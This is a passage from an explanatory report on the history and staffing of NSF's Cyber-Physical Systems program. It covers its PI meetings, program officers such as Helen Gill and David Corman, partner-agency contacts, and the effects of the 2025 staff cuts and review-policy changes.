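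Officers also managed requests from grant holders. Under NSF 13-502, grant holders who wanted extra money outside an announced opportunity first needed agreement from NSF's CPS management team. In 2025, Dubey and colleagues held online office hours for applicants twice a week until September 11, the first target date for proposals to the new computing call.

### The annual researchers' meeting

The program's most visible event was its meeting of principal investigators, the lead researchers on funded projects. CPS-VO's *NSF CPS Meetings* lists fourteen of these meetings from August 2010 to March 2025, with none in 2020 or 2023.

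The first meeting opened with remarks from the head of NSF's engineering directorate and the directors of two divisions, one in computing and one in engineering. Gill then gave the researchers a "charge" from NSF. A year later she and Baheti, one officer from each directorate, gave the charge together.

The meetings let researchers compare work across fields that seldom share a conference. The 2012 meeting had parallel sessions on medicine, energy and transportation. The 2013 program covered test facilities for robots, road vehicles and medical devices, and the 2014 meeting ended with a panel of government officials. In 2024 the organizers added a workshop where prospective applicants could learn what NSF and its review panels expected of a successful proposal.

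The 2021 meeting was online, and the 2024 and 2025 meetings were at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. The program decided not to hold one in 2026 and instead planned a series of smaller events on the field's future directions, starting in the fall. Smaller events may suit detailed discussion, but they are less likely to bring all the funded projects together.

### Helen Gill

Gill had worked on the program's central problem for years before it began. In a biography from about 2004, NSF described her as director of its Embedded and Hybrid Systems program. An embedded system is a computer built into a larger device, and a hybrid system combines discrete and continuous change. In 2008, NSF wanted a common theory for that combination.

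She had a doctorate in computer science from Auburn University and had been a principal scientist at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the federal government. She had also directed NSF's programs in software engineering and programming languages. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, she developed programs on software-enabled control, hybrid systems and programming for embedded systems. By 2004 she also co-chaired a federal group that coordinated agencies' research on high-confidence software and systems, so she had worked across agencies well before the CPS program had formal partners.

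Gill is often credited with coining the term "cyber-physical systems" around 2006. The date is plausible, because NSF's biography of her from about 2004 does not use the term and CPS-VO lists a 2006 NSF workshop with "Cyber-Physical Systems" in its title. However, the workshop does not establish who coined the term.

She was the computing directorate's contact in the first solicitation and remained so until 2013. She had retired from NSF by October of that year, but returned to the annual meeting to give a plenary talk, *CPS: The First Five Years* (2013). The virtual organization lists the talk under agriculture, energy, health care, medical devices and transportation, a range that fits the program's original aim of finding principles that would apply in many fields.

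### David Corman

Corman took over during 2013, probably between March and October. *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) Program Solicitation*, an early version of NSF 13-502 from October 2012, lists five officers, and he is not among them. He was still not second on the list in the March 2013 version. The final archived version names him beside Gill as a second contact for the computing directorate, and he gave the closing remarks at the October 2013 meeting.

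He came to the role with long industrial experience in designing and manufacturing cyber-physical systems. In 2016 CPS-VO introduced him as the program's leader and as a research associate professor at Washington University in St. Louis. He had a doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of Maryland.

In the 2014 solicitation, the first with Corman at the top of the list, NSF brought in partner agencies and put more emphasis on practical use and shared test facilities. These changes fit his background, but he may not have originated them, because while Gill was in charge, NSF had already promised to work with other agencies.

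It is unclear when Corman gave up the lead. NSF still listed him first in 2024, but without the job title and division it gave for most of the others. He was not among the three people who presented the merged program in August 2025. His role may have changed by then, although absence from one presentation is weak evidence.

### The engineering officers and Ralph Wachter

Scott Midkiff was the engineering directorate's first contact, in 2008. Baheti had replaced him by the 2010 solicitation and remained a listed contact until 2020. Before joining NSF in 1989, Baheti had worked at General Electric on control systems for jet engines and on vision-guided robots for precision welding. He therefore had industry experience with the physical side of the subject, while Gill's background was in software.

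Bruce Kramer, a manufacturing specialist, was first listed among the program's officers in 2012 and was still listed in 2024. He had worked at NSF since 1991, had taught mechanical engineering at MIT and George Washington University, and had co-founded a modem company. He was not listed in 2018, probably because NSF left his division, Civil, Mechanical and Manufacturing Innovation, off that year's solicitation. Both were listed again in 2019.

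Ralph Wachter, of the Division of Computer and Network Systems, had the longest involvement across the program's different periods. He was a contact in 2012, while Gill was in charge, and remained one throughout the time Corman was listed first. In August 2025 he helped Abhishek Dubey and Oleg Sokolsky present the program in its new form. NSF now gives applicants only a team address, so the solicitation no longer shows who leads the program.

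### Contacts at the partner agencies

Partner agencies had their own contacts, and a team needed permission from an agency's officer before it could request that agency's money. The table covers the solicitations for 2014, 2017 to 2021, and 2024.

| Agency or unit | Named contacts and years |
|---|---|
| Federal Highway Administration | David Kuehn (all seven solicitations) |
| Transportation's joint program office | Kevin Dopart (2017) |
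| Homeland Security | Daniel Massey (2017), Chase Garwood (2018), Christos Papadopoulos (2020), Benjamin Salazar (2021, 2024) |
| NASA | Yuri Gawdiak and Michael Read (2017) |
| National Institute of Food and Agriculture | Daniel Schmoldt (2017), Steven Thomson (2018, 2020, 2021, 2024) |
| NIH, biomedical imaging | Vinay Pai (2017), Tiffani Lash (2018, 2020, 2021) |
| NIH, cancer | Bradford Hesse (2017, 2018), Christopher Hartshorn (2019–2021) |
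| NIH, translational sciences | Danilo Tagle (2017–2021) |
| NIH, behavioral research | Dana Wolff-Hughes (2019–2021) |

Kuehn was the only partner contact in 2014, although Homeland Security joined at the same time. He remained the contact for highway researchers for a decade, while Homeland Security had four people in the role between 2017 and 2021. In 2019 NSF named no contact from Homeland Security or the agriculture institute, even though both were partners that year.

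Wolff-Hughes's entries also show that NIH's behavioral research office, which NSF had dropped in 2018, returned a year later. NSF's 2021 solicitation still listed it as a participating NIH unit.

### What the number of officers reveals

The number of NSF officers rose from two in 2008 to a peak of 17, then fell to 12 in 2024.

| Fiscal year | NSF officers | Partner contacts | First computing officer | First engineering officer |
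|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2 | 0 | Gill | Midkiff |
| 2010 | 2 | 0 | Gill | Baheti |
| 2012 | 5 | 0 | Gill | Baheti |
| 2013 | 6 | 0 | Gill | Baheti |
| 2014 | 10 | 1 | Corman | Baheti |
| 2017 | 10 | 9 | Corman | Baheti |
| 2018 | 11 | 6 | Corman | Baheti |
| 2019 | 17 | 4 | Corman | Baheti |
| 2020 | 17 | 7 | Corman | Jordan Berg |
| 2021 | 14 | 7 | Corman | Aranya Chakrabortty |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 | Corman | Eyad Abed |

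The 2013 row uses the archived solicitation, to which NSF had added Corman. There were also ten NSF officers in 2015.

The counts are a reasonable guide to how widely NSF spread responsibility for the program. Part of the increase in 2019 came from two officers in the education and social science directorates, which NSF had not named in 2018 and dropped again in 2020. Five of the ten officers listed in 2014 were still listed in 2024: Corman, Kramer, Wachter, Phillip Regalia and Sylvia Spengler.

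The counts are a much weaker measure of the amount of work. Gurdip Singh, a contact in 2015, had duties in five NSF programs, so ten names could represent far fewer than ten full-time jobs. The number of officers did not change in line with funding either. NSF named 17 in both 2019 and 2020, although the program's expected funding fell by about two-thirds. The lists also omit some people who took part. Michael Branicky helped present the program in November 2008, when only Gill and Midkiff were official contacts.

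The order of the names also became less informative in 2020, when NSF began grouping officers by division, with the computing divisions first. Baheti moved from second place to fifteenth, which does not necessarily mean that he had a smaller role.

### Rotators and the 2025 staff cuts

Some NSF staff are permanent and others are rotators, who come from a university or another employer for a few years. Sankar Basu, a CPS contact for much of the program's history, was a permanent employee. Jim Kurose, who ran the computing directorate in 2016, was on leave from the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

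NSF did not mark rotators on its lists, but several officers' careers fit the pattern. In 2016, CPS-VO introduced four future officers as university researchers: Jonathan Sprinkle of Arizona, Sandip Roy of Washington State, Chakrabortty of North Carolina State and Dubey of Vanderbilt. Sprinkle was a CPS contact in 2018 and 2019, and Roy in 2020. Singh moved from Kansas State University to NSF in 2014 and served as a program director until 2016. By that year's meeting he was an associate dean at Syracuse University, but he still worked with NSF as an expert.

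Rotators bring recent research experience, which is useful in a field that changes quickly. They also leave often, and many know the applicants because they come from the same research community. Long-serving officers such as Kramer and Wachter could preserve knowledge of earlier decisions when others left.

In May 2025 NSF planned to cut its temporary workforce by 81 percent, from 368 employees to 70 positions. Those employees included rotators and staff in a separate visiting scientist program. Harvey reports that NSF's chief management officer announced the plan in an internal memo, along with a cut in senior executive positions from 143 to 59. Remote employees had to start working full-time at headquarters by June 16. NSF had already fired about a tenth of its workforce in February.

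The memo set a target for cutting temporary staff, but it is unclear how much of the cut NSF carried out. Dubey was still with the CPS program that August, though the type of appointment he held is also unclear.

Harvey reported no specific reason for the figure of 70, though the cuts were part of a wider restructuring. Fewer temporary posts could reduce turnover and leave decisions with people who know NSF well. But the CPS program needs officers who understand software, control and several areas of application, and a small permanent staff may not cover all of them. In May 2025, thirteen former NSF directors asked Congress to reject the White House's proposed budget for the agency, but they were not commenting on the plan for rotators.

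### More discretion over reviews

The restructuring announced in December 2025 also gave program officers more freedom to decide how many reviews a proposal needs. They can save time by asking for fewer when a proposal is clearly weak or its early reviews agree. That would be especially useful if NSF has to handle the same number of proposals with a smaller staff.

The risk is greater for cyber-physical systems than for a narrower subject. A proposal for an artificial pancreas, for instance, may need one reviewer who understands the software, another who understands the control method and a third who knows how doctors treat diabetes. With only two reviews, an officer could easily miss a serious flaw in the part that neither reviewer knows well. A rejected applicant would also have fewer comments for revising the proposal. The new policy's success in the program will therefore depend heavily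 on whether officers recognize when a proposal needs another expert.
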